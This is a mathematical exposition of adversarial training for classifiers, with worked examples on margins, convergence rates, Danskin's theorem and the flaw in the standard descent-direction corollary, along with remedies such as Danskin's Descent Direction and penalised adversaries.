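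This is stronger than the sublevel-set argument, which guaranteed a larger distance only when $\varepsilon$ was equal to $d$. Here $\varepsilon$ may be anything, and the proof does not even assume that the worst-case loss falls. The formula for the change in $d$ explains why. Its numerator was the inner product of the parameter gradients at the boundary and at the worst perturbation, which for this classifier is

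$$\Big\langle x - y d\,\tfrac{w}{\|w\|},\; x - y\varepsilon\,\tfrac{w}{\|w\|}\Big\rangle = \|x\|^2 - d^2 \ge 0.$$

The $\varepsilon$ cancels out. The adversary changes the input by a multiple of $w$, so the change affects the weight vector's length but, for a small step, does not directly affect its direction.

The limit on the learning rate is necessary. Let $x = (1, 0)$ with class $+1$, $w = (0.004, 0.003)$, $\varepsilon = 0.7$ and $\eta = 1$. The weights are so small that the step overshoots and changes the second weight to $-0.207$. The worst-case loss falls slightly, from 0.693 to 0.688, but the distance from $x$ to the decision boundary also falls, from 0.80 to 0.73.

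Since a clean training step also turns $w$ towards $yx$, one may wonder what the adversary contributes. The answer is speed. Charles, Wright and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, consider the input $x = (1, 0)$ and the starting weights $(0, c)$, which point in a useless direction. Clean training never changes the second weight, and the first grows only logarithmically because the loss flattens out once the prediction is correct. Reaching a distance $\alpha$ therefore takes roughly $\exp(\alpha c/\sqrt{1 - \alpha^2})$ steps. (The paper gives a lower bound of $\exp(c/(1-\alpha))$, which is too high. For $c = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$ it comes to 7.4 steps, but the second step already gives a distance of 0.66. The exponential growth with $c$ is correct.)

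Adversarial training shrinks the useless second weight at every step. The slope $\lambda$ in adversarial training also stays above one half until the distance reaches $\varepsilon$, because the worst-case logit margin is negative until then. With a learning rate of 1 and a target distance of 0.5, clean training needs 19 steps from $c = 5$ and about 320 from $c = 10$. Adversarial training with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ needs 4 steps from $c = 5$ and 6 from $c = 10$.

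### One input and the $\ell_\infty$ norm

Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the proof fails because the perturbation is no longer a multiple of $w$. A step now changes each weight by

$$w_j' = w_j + \eta\lambda\,(y x_j - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_j)).$$

Take $x = (2, 1)$ with class $+1$, $w = (1, 0.1)$, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\eta = 1$. The $\ell_\infty$ distance from $x$ to the decision boundary is $2.1/1.1 \approx 1.91$, well above $\varepsilon$. An adversarial training step adds a multiple of $(1.5, 0.5)$ to the weights, which gives $w' \approx (1.26, 0.19)$. The worst-case loss falls from 0.192 to 0.128, but the distance also falls, to 1.87.

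A smaller learning rate would not help. The $\ell_\infty$ distance is an average of the feature values 2 and 1, weighted in proportion to $w$, so it is largest when all the weight is on the first feature. But the gradient step also increases the second weight, because the second feature's value exceeds $\varepsilon$ and so stays positive after the attack. As long as the second weight is less than a third of the first, a step of any size raises its share and brings the boundary closer.

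### Two inputs

The Euclidean guarantee also fails when the step averages over two inputs. For example, if both inputs have class $+1$, with $x_1 = (3, 0)$, $x_2 = (0, 1)$, $w = (1, 1)$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, one step of size 1 on the mean worst-case logistic loss changes the weights to approximately $(1.065, 1.136)$.

| | Worst-case loss | Worst-case logit margin | Boundary distance |
|---|---|---|---|
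| $x_1$ | 0.064 → 0.054 | 2.72 → 2.88 | 2.12 → 2.05 |
| $x_2$ | 0.398 → 0.363 | 0.72 → 0.82 | 0.707 → 0.730 |
| Mean | 0.231 → 0.209 | | |

The worst-case loss falls for each input as well as on average, so the first two links hold. The third fails for $x_1$ because the decision boundary moves closer to it. The step lengthens $w$ from 1.41 to 1.56, which raises both logit margins as multiplying the logits by a constant would. For $x_1$, this increase outweighs the decrease caused by the change in the direction of $w$.

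The direction changes in favour of $x_2$ because its loss is still steep, with a slope of 0.33 compared with 0.06 for $x_1$. Although $x_1$ is three times as long, its extra length does not make up for its smaller slope.

No other training method could have avoided the conflict. If $w$ makes an angle $\theta$ with the first axis, the distances from the boundary to the two inputs are $3\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$. Between 0 and 90 degrees, one shrinks whenever the other grows, so any update that changes the direction of $w$ brings the boundary closer to one of the inputs, and no update can increase both distances. The results about long training runs instead concern the smallest distance in the training set.

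### Where a long run ends up

Charles and colleagues show how many steps it takes until every training input has a distance of at least $\varepsilon$. They assume that $\varepsilon < \gamma$ and that no input is longer than 1. Their simplest case is an adversarial version of the perceptron, a classical learning rule that processes one input at a time. The adversarial version adds $yx - \varepsilon w/\|w\|$ to the weights if the input's distance is at most $\varepsilon$, and otherwise leaves them unchanged.

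Let $w^*$ be the unit vector that achieves the largest possible distance $\gamma$. Each update raises $\langle w, w^*\rangle$ by at least $\gamma - \varepsilon$, and raises $\|w\|^2$ by at most $(1 + \varepsilon)^2$. Starting from zero weights, $T$ updates give

$$T(\gamma - \varepsilon) \le \langle w, w^*\rangle \le \|w\| \le \sqrt{T}\,(1 + \varepsilon), \qquad\text{so}\qquad T \le \Big(\frac{1 + \varepsilon}{\gamma - \varepsilon}\Big)^2.$$

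With $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.25$, the rule stops after at most 25 updates, and every input is then certifiably safe at $\varepsilon$. The proof tracks how well $w$ aligns with $w^*$ rather than the inputs' distances to the decision boundary. Before the rule stops, an update for one input may reduce those distances for others.

For gradient descent on the logistic loss, the mean worst-case loss falls at a rate of about $\ln(t)^2/t$ over $t$ steps. Charles and colleagues use the fact that losses are never negative to get from this mean to individual inputs. If the mean over $n$ inputs is at most $\ln 2/n$, then no input has a worst-case loss above $\ln 2$, so each is at least $\varepsilon$ from the decision boundary. This inference holds because the mean has become very small, regardless of how each input's loss changed during training. The number of steps needed grows no faster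 than $1/(\gamma - \varepsilon)$ raised to any power above 2.

The margin depends on the gradient updates as much as on the adversarial examples. Charles and colleagues also analyse a training method that collects all adversarial examples found so far and picks an arbitrary linear classifier that labels them correctly. Even with two training inputs, the margin may then stay below a small target for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of features.

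In experiments by Charles and colleagues, gradient-based adversarial training quickly reached a distance of $\varepsilon$ and then slowed down. This is consistent with the slope $\lambda$, which drops below one half once an input's distance exceeds $\varepsilon$ and then keeps shrinking. When each step used a single example from an iris flower dataset, the smallest distance fluctuated. The researchers attribute this to steps that increase the margin at one flower but may reduce it at others.

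Li and colleagues show that, for Euclidean perturbations with $\varepsilon < \gamma$, adversarial training turns the weights toward the direction that maximizes the smallest distance from the training points to the decision boundary. Clean training approaches the same direction, but adversarial training can get there much faster. If $\varepsilon$ is set just below $\gamma$, and closer to it for longer planned runs, the error in direction after $T$ steps is roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$, compared with $1/\log T$ for clean training. Choosing $\varepsilon$ this way requires knowing $\gamma$ quite precisely before training starts.

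In the two-input example, the limiting direction is $(1, 3)$, which puts both inputs at a distance of 0.949 from the decision boundary. The distance of $x_2$ therefore grows by about a third, while that of $x_1$ falls by more than half from its initial 2.12. Both distances remain far larger than $\varepsilon = 0.2$.

For $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, the weights approach the direction that would have the largest Euclidean margin if every input were replaced by its whole perturbation set. Every training input then has an $\ell_\infty$ distance of at least $\varepsilon$ from the decision boundary, but this direction need not maximise the smallest such distance. For the single input $(2, 1)$ with $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the limiting direction is $(3, 1)$, which gives a distance of 1.75. The classifier that began at 1.91 therefore ends with a smaller distance than it started with. Li and colleagues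 point out that the limit approaches the best $\ell_\infty$ classifier if $\varepsilon$ is raised towards $\gamma$.

Li and colleagues prove their results for small learning rates. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) extends the $\ell_\infty$ result to any constant learning rate and shows that the error in direction after $t$ steps is at most a constant times $\ln\ln t/\ln t$, improving on the previous bound of $1/\sqrt{\ln t}$. It also gives a dataset of two inputs on which the error shrinks at exactly the new rate, so no better general bound is possible. The rate is still extremely slow, since $\ln\ln t/\ln t$ is 0.19 after a million steps and 0.12 after a trillion.

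### A loss that keeps rising

Another result in the same paper seems to contradict this convergence. For any $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 2, Feng and Paudice construct a dataset on which the worst-case loss rises infinitely often at any constant learning rate. In clean training on linearly separable data, by contrast, the loss may fluctuate at first, but after some point it never rises again.

Their dataset has a single input of class $+1$, with one large feature and $q^2$ small ones:

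$$x = (2,\, 1/q,\, \dots,\, 1/q).$$

The small features are below $\varepsilon$, so the adversary can reverse each of them, and the best weight for them is zero. But gradient descent has trouble keeping the weights there. When a small weight is positive, the step lowers it by $\eta\lambda(\varepsilon - 1/q)$, and when it is negative, the step raises it by $\eta\lambda(\varepsilon + 1/q)$. These amounts don't shrink near zero, because the slope of the $\ell_1$ norm is the same at any distance from zero, so a weight that is already close to zero jumps past it. Each jump does little harm, but the harm adds up because all the small weights jump together.

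Feng and Paudice choose a very large $q$ for their proof, but the effect already appears with ten features. The table shows the first steps for $q = 3$, $\varepsilon = 1$ and a learning rate of 1, starting from zero weights.

| Step | First weight | Each of the nine small weights | Worst-case loss | Boundary distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.50 | −0.17 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
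| 3 | 2.12 | 0.66 | 2.00 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 1.66 |

The first weight improves at every step, but steps 2 and 3 still raise the loss and bring the boundary closer because the nine small weights increase the adversary's power more than the first weight reduces it.

One might expect the problem to disappear as $\lambda$ goes to zero and the jumps get smaller. It does not, because the progress of the first weight slows down by the same factor. Late in training, $\lambda$ hardly changes from one step to the next. Consider two steps in which the small weights go from positive to negative and back to positive. The $\varepsilon$ terms almost cancel, and each small weight ends up about $2\eta\lambda/q$ higher than it began. Every unit of positive small weight costs $\varepsilon - 1/q$ in worst-case logit margin, so the $q^2$ small weights together cost $2\eta\lambda(\varepsilon q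 - 1)$. The first weight contributes a gain of $2\eta\lambda(2 - \varepsilon)^2$. The worst-case logit margin therefore falls over the two steps if

$$\varepsilon q - 1 > (2 - \varepsilon)^2.$$

In the ten-feature example, this becomes $2 > 1$. Feng and Paudice prove that such pairs of steps recur forever, because the small weights can neither stay positive nor stay negative. At least one step in each pair must raise the loss.

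The boundary distance also falls over such a pair, because it equals $\varepsilon + m/\|w\|_1$, where $m$ is positive by then and shrinks while $\|w\|_1$ grows. So the certified radius decreases infinitely often during a run that converges to the best possible classifier for this input, which puts all weight on the first feature and has a boundary distance of 2. The run can still converge because the decreases become smaller and smaller.

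Another part of the theorem concerns the speed of training. For any number of steps $T > 64/\varepsilon$, Feng and Paudice choose $q = 4T^2$ and show that the loss after $T$ steps is at least $\ln(1 + \varepsilon/192)$ for every learning rate, because small rates make too little progress and large ones cause jumps that are too big. This part matters less in practice, since with $\varepsilon = 1$ the dataset needs more than 285 million features and the bound is about 0.005. An input is safe when its worst-case loss is below 0.69, so the bound alone does not show that training has failed. For large learning rates, however, the proof does show this, because the adversary can still succeed after $T$ steps.

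### A guarantee in the limit and a guarantee for each step

For Euclidean perturbations, a training step can shrink the smallest distance in the training set even when the weights already point in the ideal direction, so the long-run results do not guarantee growth at each step. This happens with the earlier inputs $x_1 = (3, 0)$ and $x_2 = (0, 1)$ when $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the learning rate is 1, and the weights start at $w = (1, 3)$. Both inputs then have a distance of 0.949 and the same loss, so their slopes are equal, and the longer input $x_1$ has more influence on the step. The weights move to about $(1.12, 3.03)$. The worst-case loss falls for both inputs, and its mean falls from 0.090 to 0.076. The distance of $x_1$ grows to 1.044, but the distance of $x_2$, now the smallest, drops to 0.938.

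Later steps eventually correct this imbalance. As the norm of the weight vector grows, even a small difference in distance produces a large difference in the slope of the loss, so the input closer to the boundary dominates the gradient. The limit theorems depend on this mechanism, but it works only once the norm is large, and the norm grows slowly, at a logarithmic rate. If training stops after a fixed number of steps, the last step, or the last thousand, may have reduced the smallest certified radius.

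For nonlinear networks, even the guarantee in the limit is weaker. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026) reviews results on clean training, where gradient descent also tends towards large-margin solutions. Most of the proven convergence rates apply only to linear classifiers, and in some nonlinear settings training approaches a solution that is provably not the most robust one available.

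## Smooth losses with more than one worst perturbation

For a linear classifier with nonzero weights, exactly one Euclidean perturbation in the set does the most damage. Other classifiers can have several worst perturbations for the same input, and an adversarial training step uses the gradient at only one of them. Such a step can raise the worst-case loss even if the loss is perfectly smooth in the parameters and the attack finds an exact maximum. The first of the four links then fails. (Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, a linear classifier has such ties whenever a weight is exactly zero, because shifting that feature up or down then has no effect on the score.)

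### Danskin's theorem

Fix an input and its label, and let $g(\theta, \delta)$ be the loss at perturbation $\delta$. The worst-case loss is $\varphi(\theta) = \max_{\delta \in S} g(\theta, \delta)$, where $S$ is the perturbation set. Danskin's theorem, which dates from the 1960s, describes how $\varphi$ changes when the parameters start to move in a direction $h$. It assumes that $S$ is closed and bounded, and that the gradient of $g$ with respect to $\theta$ exists and varies continuously with both $\theta$ and $\delta$. Then

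$$\varphi'(\theta; h) = \lim_{t \to 0^+} \frac{\varphi(\theta + th) - \varphi(\theta)}{t} = \max_{\delta \in S^*(\theta)} \langle h, \nabla_\theta\, g(\theta, \delta) \rangle,$$

where $S^*(\theta)$ is the set of all maximisers. During a very short move, a perturbation whose loss was clearly below the maximum cannot catch up. The maximum therefore changes at the rate of whichever maximiser's loss rises fastest.

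When the maximiser is unique, the right-hand side is an inner product with one vector, the gradient of $\varphi$. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) states the theorem without requiring a unique maximiser, equating the gradient of the maximum with the gradient at a maximiser. Its only caveat is that PGD does not solve the inner problem exactly.

The limit in the formula is one-sided, since $t$ takes only positive values. If a function has a gradient, reversing the direction reverses the sign of its rate of change. A maximum of several functions may not have this property. For example, $|\theta|$, the larger of $\theta$ and $-\theta$, increases in both directions from $\theta = 0$.

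### The gap in the corollary

From the theorem, Mądry and colleagues derive the corollary that justifies the usual training step. Pick any maximiser and let $v$ be the loss gradient there. As long as $v$ is not zero, they conclude, $-v$ is a descent direction for the worst-case loss. Their proof applies the theorem to the direction $+v$:

$$\varphi'(\theta; v) = \max_{\delta \in S^*(\theta)} \langle v, \nabla_\theta\, g(\theta, \delta) \rangle \ge \langle v, v \rangle > 0.$$

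This proves that the worst-case loss rises along $v$. The training step goes the other way, and for that direction the theorem gives

$$\varphi'(\theta; -v) = -\min_{\delta \in S^*(\theta)} \langle v, \nabla_\theta\, g(\theta, \delta) \rangle.$$

The step is certain to lower the worst-case loss only if $v$ has a positive inner product with the gradient at every maximiser. If any of these inner products is negative, the worst-case loss rises.

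The lecture slides *Mathematics of Data* (Cevher, 2023) mark the corollary as "proven wrong!" and give the counterexample $g(\theta, \delta) = \theta\delta$ with $\delta$ between $-1$ and $1$. The worst-case loss is $|\theta|$. At $\theta = 0$ every perturbation is a maximiser, and the gradient with respect to $\theta$ at $\delta = 1$ is 1. A step of size $\eta$ against this gradient moves $\theta$ to $-\eta$ and raises the worst-case loss from 0 to $\eta$. This refutes the corollary, but no step could have reduced the worst-case loss, because $\theta = 0$ already minimises it.

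### A step that fails at every learning rate

With two parameters, the same failure can happen where improvement is possible. Let $a = (1, 0)$ and $b = (-0.5, 1)$, and let the loss interpolate between two linear functions of $\theta$:

$$g(\theta, \delta) = (1 - \delta)\, a \cdot \theta + \delta\, b \cdot \theta, \qquad 0 \le \delta \le 1.$$

The worst-case loss is the larger of $a \cdot \theta$ and $b \cdot \theta$. At $\theta = 0$ both are zero and all perturbations tie. If the attack returns $\delta = 0$, the gradient is $a$, and the step gives $\theta = -\eta a = (-\eta, 0)$. The loss at $\delta = 0$ falls to $-\eta$, but the loss at $\delta = 1$ rises to $0.5\eta$ because $a \cdot b = -0.5$. The worst-case loss therefore increases for every $\eta > 0$, and a smaller learning rate only makes the increase smaller.

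For some of the tied perturbations, a step against the gradient lowers the worst-case loss. The gradient at $\delta$ is $(1 - \delta)a + \delta b$, and this happens if $\delta$ lies between $2/7$ and $2/3$. The loss is the same at all the tied perturbations, so it has no slope in $\delta$ and PGD stays at its random starting point, which lies in this range 38% of the time.

The direction that works best comes from the convex hull of the gradients, the set $C$ of all their weighted averages. Finding the direction of steepest descent means choosing $h$, of length at most 1, so that its largest inner product with any vector in $C$ is as low as possible. Exchanging the minimum and the maximum, which the minimax theorem allows here, gives

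$$\min_{\|h\| \le 1} \max_{v \in C} \langle h, v \rangle = \max_{v \in C} \min_{\|h\| \le 1} \langle h, v \rangle = -\min_{v \in C} \|v\|.$$

The steepest descent direction therefore points opposite to $p$, the shortest vector in the hull. For $a$ and $b$, $p$ is about $(0.308, 0.462)$, a weighted average of 54% $a$ and 46% $b$. Its inner product with both $a$ and $b$ is 0.308, so a step $-\eta p$ lowers both losses by $0.308\eta$. In the example with $|\theta|$, the hull is the interval from $-1$ to $1$, which contains zero, confirming that there was no descent direction.

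A small change to the example gives it a decision boundary. Take an input with one feature, $\varepsilon = 1$, and the margin loss

$$L(\theta, \delta) = \delta^2 - 1 + \frac{1 - \delta}{2}\, a \cdot \theta + \frac{1 + \delta}{2}\, b \cdot \theta.$$

At $\theta = 0$ the prediction is correct for $|\delta| < 1$, and the boundary is at distance 1 on both sides of the input. The loss curves upwards in $\delta$, so its maximum over the perturbation set is always at one of the two ends, where it equals $a \cdot \theta$ or $b \cdot \theta$. The table compares three steps from $\theta = 0$ with $\eta = 0.1$.

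| Step | Loss at $\delta = -1$ | Loss at $\delta = 1$ | Worst-case loss | Boundary distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $-\eta a$ | −0.100 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.976 |
| $-\eta b$ | 0.050 | −0.125 | 0.050 | 0.976 |
| $-\eta p$ | −0.031 | −0.031 | −0.031 | 1.015 |

Although $\varepsilon$ equals the boundary distance here, the sublevel-set argument gives no guarantee, because neither of the two ordinary training steps lowers the worst-case loss. Each step pushes one side of the boundary outwards and pulls the other in, so an exact certificate would give a smaller radius. Ding and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the nearest boundary point is unique.

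### Combining the gradients

Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) found the error in the corollary in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*. They prove that a gradient step computed at an optimal adversarial example can increase the worst-case loss at any learning rate, and they propose a replacement called Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi).

A perturbation set can contain infinitely many maximisers, so DDi uses a finite number $M$ of them. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), which adapts the method to language processing, describes the procedure. DDi collects $M$ adversarial examples, computes the parameter gradient at each, and looks for the best combination of these gradients with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. By the calculation above, the best combination is the shortest one. With $M = 1$, DDi reduces to ordinary adversarial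 training.

The guarantee depends on which examples DDi collects. If it finds only $\delta = -1$ in the example with the boundary, it takes the same harmful step as ordinary training. DDi also needs more computation, since each update takes $M$ attacks and $M$ gradients.

On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues found that DDi was more stable than PGD training and increased robustness faster early in training. The faster start applies to networks with smooth activation functions and without batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network by their mean and spread over the current batch. PGD training gave better results on networks that combine ReLU units with batch normalisation, and Latorre and colleagues say current theory cannot explain why.

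Danskin's theorem does not cover the kinks of ReLU units or batch normalisation. Batch normalisation makes the loss on one image depend on the other images in the batch, so an attacker cannot find each image's worst perturbation separately. In a seminar talk on the work of Robey and colleagues, Cevher, a co-author of both papers, presented a comparison on CIFAR-10 that met the theory's assumptions. The DDi team then added back batch normalisation, ReLU units and momentum, which carries part of each update into the next.

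Adversarial training does not need batch normalisation to succeed. *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* reports experiments with the image network ResNet50 on ImageNet, a large photograph dataset. Accuracy under PGD was 23.56% without normalisation layers and 13.57% with batch normalisation. Accuracy on clean images was also higher without normalisation layers, at 74.06% compared with 59.28%. The experiments did not include DDi, so they do not explain why PGD does better than DDi when a network has both ReLU units and batch normalisation.

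### Exact ties and near-ties

One could defend the corollary by arguing that exact ties hardly ever occur, and the mathematics largely supports this. *Assisting the Adversary to Improve GAN Training* (2020) deals with generative adversarial networks, where training a generator against an adversary leads to the same kind of min-max problem. Building on work by Milgrom and Segal, it proves that the gradient of $\varphi$ equals the gradient of $g$ at a maximiser wherever both exist. This holds because the difference $\varphi(\theta) - g(\theta, \delta^*)$ is never negative, and it is zero at the current parameters if $\delta^*$ is a maximiser there. The difference therefore has a minimum at that point, so its gradient is zero.

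So wherever $\varphi$ has a gradient, the loss has that same gradient at every maximiser, and it doesn't matter which one the attack returns. Under Danskin's assumptions, $\varphi$ changes at a bounded rate near any given point, so by Rademacher's theorem it has a gradient almost everywhere. For a smooth loss and an exact maximiser, the corollary is therefore correct except on a set of parameters with measure zero.

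But a descent direction only guarantees that a sufficiently small step lowers the loss, and that step can have to be very small when two perturbations are nearly tied for worst. For the earlier loss that interpolates between $a \cdot \theta$ and $b \cdot \theta$, the starting point $\theta = (0.01, 0.005)$ gives $a \cdot \theta = 0.01$ and $b \cdot \theta = 0$. The worst perturbation is now unique, $\delta = 0$, and $-a$ is a true descent direction. After a step of size $\eta$ in that direction, the worst-case loss is the larger of $0.01 - \eta$ and $0.5\eta$, so it falls only if $\eta < 0.02$. A step of size 0.1 raises it from 0.01 to 0.05.

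For two competing perturbations whose losses are linear in the parameters, a step of size $\eta$ helps only if $\eta < G/c$, where $G$ is the gap between their losses and $-c$ is the inner product of their gradients. Exact ties have measure zero, but a step of fixed size also fails at near-ties, which fill a whole region around them.

Training also tends to move the parameters into this region. A step lowers the loss at the current worst perturbation and, if the gradients conflict, raises it at the second-worst, so the gap between the two losses closes. Further steps from the near-tie, with a learning rate of 0.1, give the following sequence of worst-case losses.

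| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case loss | 0.01 | 0.05 | −0.04 | −0.025 | −0.09 | −0.10 | −0.14 | −0.175 | −0.19 | −0.25 | −0.24 |

Steps 1, 3 and 10 raise the loss, but the run makes good progress overall. The worst perturbation switches between the two ends, so the updates alternate between $-\eta a$ and $-\eta b$. Over a long run, about 46% of the updates use $b$, which matches the weight of $b$ in the shortest vector $p$. The average update therefore has the direction that DDi computes at every step. Ten steps along $-\eta p$ would have ended at −0.30, only a little lower than this run did.

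This may be why Cevher remarks that in practice "the lack of descent does not seem to matter". For convex problems there is a proof. Suppose the loss is convex in the parameters for every perturbation. Then $\varphi$ is convex too, and the gradient $v$ at any maximiser satisfies $\langle v, \theta - \theta' \rangle \ge \varphi(\theta) - \varphi(\theta')$ for all other parameters $\theta'$. If $\theta'$ has a lower worst-case loss, the inner product is positive, and

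$$\|\theta - \eta v - \theta'\|^2 = \|\theta - \theta'\|^2 - 2\eta \langle v, \theta - \theta' \rangle + \eta^2 \|v\|^2$$

is smaller than $\|\theta - \theta'\|^2$ for small $\eta$. The step brings the parameters closer to the better solution even if it raises the loss on the way. Neural networks are not convex in their parameters, so for them this is only an analogy.

It is less clear how often real networks come close to a harmful tie. When Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD, it reached local maxima with similar losses. These maxima were about as far apart as random points in the perturbation set, and at nearly right angles to each other. On the line between two of them, the loss dipped in the middle and was highest at the ends, much like the margin loss in the boundary example. In his talk on the work of Robey and colleagues, Cevher showed a similar pattern and concluded that optimised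 perturbations "are typically not unique".

Both observations concern near-ties, because the losses were similar but not identical. Whether a step does harm depends on the parameter gradients at the competing maxima, which neither observation includes. Two perturbations can be far apart in the input and still have similar parameter gradients, so one step lowers the loss at both. To show that near-ties do harm, a study would need to measure the inner products of these gradients and compare them with the gaps in loss and the learning rate.

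### Kinks from ReLU units

The kinks of ReLU networks can cause the same failure as a tie, even without an adversary, because

$$\max(a \cdot \theta,\, b \cdot \theta) = a \cdot \theta + \mathrm{ReLU}\big((b - a) \cdot \theta\big).$$

Suppose a network has this loss on an unaltered input. If the training program takes the slope of ReLU at zero to be 0, it computes the gradient $a$ at $\theta = 0$, and a step against this gradient raises the loss to $0.5\eta$, as before.

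Mądry and colleagues argue that the kinks have measure zero, so that training never lands on one. This would be convincing if the perturbations were random. But an attack looks for the highest point, and the highest point of a piecewise linear function is often where two pieces meet, like the ridge of a roof. Consider a loss with one parameter,

$$g(\theta, \delta) = \theta - 2|\delta - \theta|, \qquad -1 \le \delta \le 1,$$

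which a network can build from two ReLU units, since $|t| = \mathrm{ReLU}(t) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-t)$. For every $\theta$ between $-1$ and $1$ there is exactly one maximiser, $\delta = \theta$, and it sits on the kink. The worst-case loss is $\theta$ itself, with slope 1, so training should decrease $\theta$.

Let $\theta = 0.5$, and suppose the attack stops at $\delta = 0.499$. The loss there is 0.498, almost the maximum of 0.5. But the gradient with respect to $\theta$ is $-1$, so the training step increases $\theta$ and raises the worst-case loss by $\eta$. If the attack stops at 0.501 instead, the gradient is 3, which has the right sign but is three times too large. Stopping closer to the maximiser doesn't help, because the gradient is $-1$ at every point just below it and 3 just above.

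A version of Danskin's theorem by the mathematician Frank Clarke covers losses with kinks. It replaces the gradient with a set, the Clarke subdifferential $\partial\varphi(\theta)$, which consists of all limits of gradients at nearby points where $\varphi$ has one, together with their weighted averages. For $|\theta|$ at zero, this is the interval from $-1$ to $1$. If $g$ satisfies Danskin's assumptions, $\partial\varphi(\theta)$ is exactly the hull $C$ of the gradients at the maximisers. With ReLU kinks, the theorem guarantees only an inclusion:

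$$\partial\varphi(\theta) \subseteq \mathrm{conv}\Big\{\lim_{k \to \infty} \nabla_\theta\, g(\theta_k, \delta_k) \;:\; \theta_k \to \theta,\; \delta_k \to \delta^* \in S^*(\theta)\Big\},$$

where conv denotes the convex hull. In the example with the ridge, the left side contains only the number 1, and the right side is the whole interval from $-1$ to $3$.

The shortest vector in the larger set gives a descent direction whenever it is not zero, because it has a positive inner product with every vector in the set, including those in $\partial\varphi(\theta)$. But in the example, the interval contains zero. A method that collected the gradients at 0.499 and 0.501 and took their shortest combination would get zero and stop, although the worst-case loss could still fall. The average of the two gradients is 1, which is the correct slope.

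PGD training is closer to averaging than to searching for the shortest combination. Mądry and colleagues use one new random starting point each time an image comes up in training, so the errors on the two sides of a ridge can cancel over time. This could contribute to PGD's advantage on ReLU networks, but a loss with a single parameter is weak evidence about a deep network.

### Attacks that miss the maximum

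Such a small error in the perturbation did so much harm because of the kink in the loss. Replacing $|t|$ with $\sqrt{t^2 + 0.01^2}$ smooths the kink, and the gradient at $\delta = 0.499$ becomes 0.80 instead of $-1$. This is close to the correct slope of 1, and the step lowers the worst-case loss.

For smooth losses, one can calculate how accurate an attack has to be. After the attack has stopped at $\hat\delta$, the input gradient there gives the quantity

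$$c(\hat\delta) = \max_{\delta \in S} \langle \delta - \hat\delta, \nabla_\delta\, g(\theta, \hat\delta) \rangle.$$

The Frank-Wolfe gap measures how much the loss could still rise within the perturbation set if its slope stayed constant. For the $\ell_\infty$ norm it equals $\varepsilon\|\nabla_\delta g\|_1 - \langle \hat\delta, \nabla_\delta g \rangle$, so computing it takes only one more gradient. *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ma et al., 2019) uses it to measure how far an attack has converged.

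Suppose the loss is strongly concave in the perturbation, curving downwards at a rate of at least $\mu$ in every direction. Comparing the loss at $\hat\delta$ and at the maximiser $\delta^*$ gives $\|\hat\delta - \delta^*\|^2 \le c(\hat\delta)/\mu$. If the parameter gradient changes by at most $M$ per unit of perturbation, the gradient at $\hat\delta$ differs from the gradient at $\delta^*$ by at most $M\sqrt{c(\hat\delta)/\mu}$. The step follows a true descent direction whenever the norm of the gradient at $\hat\delta$ exceeds this bound.

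As an example, take $g(\theta, \delta) = \theta - 5(\delta - \theta)^2$ with $\theta = 0.5$ and $\delta$ again between $-1$ and $1$, so that $\mu = M = 10$. An attack that stops at $\hat\delta = 0.49$ has $c = 0.051$, and the error of the parameter gradient is at most 0.71. The gradient there is 0.9, so a small enough step lowers the worst-case loss. (The true error is only 0.1.)

Strong concavity forces the maximiser to be unique, but the loss of an image classifier is not normally strongly concave in the perturbation. Without strong concavity, a small $c$ is little evidence that PGD has found the worst perturbation, since $c$ is zero at every local maximum, however low. In the example with the boundary, let $a \cdot \theta = 0$ and $b \cdot \theta = 0.01$, so that the loss is 0 at the left end of the perturbation set and 0.01 at the right end. The right end is then the only maximiser. But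 the loss dips in between, so PGD moves to the left end from almost half of all starting points, and $c$ is zero there.

The training step then lowers the loss at the left end by $\eta$ and raises the worst-case loss to $0.01 + 0.5\eta$. This happens at every learning rate, as with an exact tie. Restricting the perturbation set, as Mądry and colleagues do, does not help here because the true maximum lies outside the smaller set.

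Restarting the attack and keeping the worst perturbation found reduces the risk. Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in restarts during training, because each image gets a new starting point in the next pass. In the example, two random starts per step would miss the right end a quarter of the time, and ten would miss it about once in a thousand steps. But no practical number of restarts reliably finds a maximum that PGD reaches from a tiny share of starting points.

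## A penalty that makes the worst perturbation unique

When several perturbations tie for worst, an adversarial training step can fail even for a smooth loss. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, rule out such ties by changing the adversary. Instead of limiting the perturbation to norm $\varepsilon$, they allow any perturbation and subtract a penalty proportional to its squared length. The penalised worst-case loss of one input is then

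$$\varphi_\gamma(\theta) = \max_\delta \Big\{ \ell(\theta, x + \delta, y) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\|\delta\|^2 \Big\},$$

with the Euclidean norm. A large $\gamma$ makes long perturbations unprofitable, so it plays the role of a small $\varepsilon$. (In their experiments the penalty is $\gamma\|\delta\|^2$, so the values of $\gamma$ below are twice those in the paper.)

### Strong concavity

Suppose the input gradient of the loss changes by at most $\Lambda$ per unit of perturbation. The loss then curves upwards at a rate of at most $\Lambda$ in any direction, and subtracting the penalty lowers this curvature by $\gamma$ in every direction. If $\gamma > \Lambda$, the penalised loss is strongly concave with rate $\mu = \gamma - \Lambda$, so it has one maximiser and no other local maxima where gradient ascent could get stuck.

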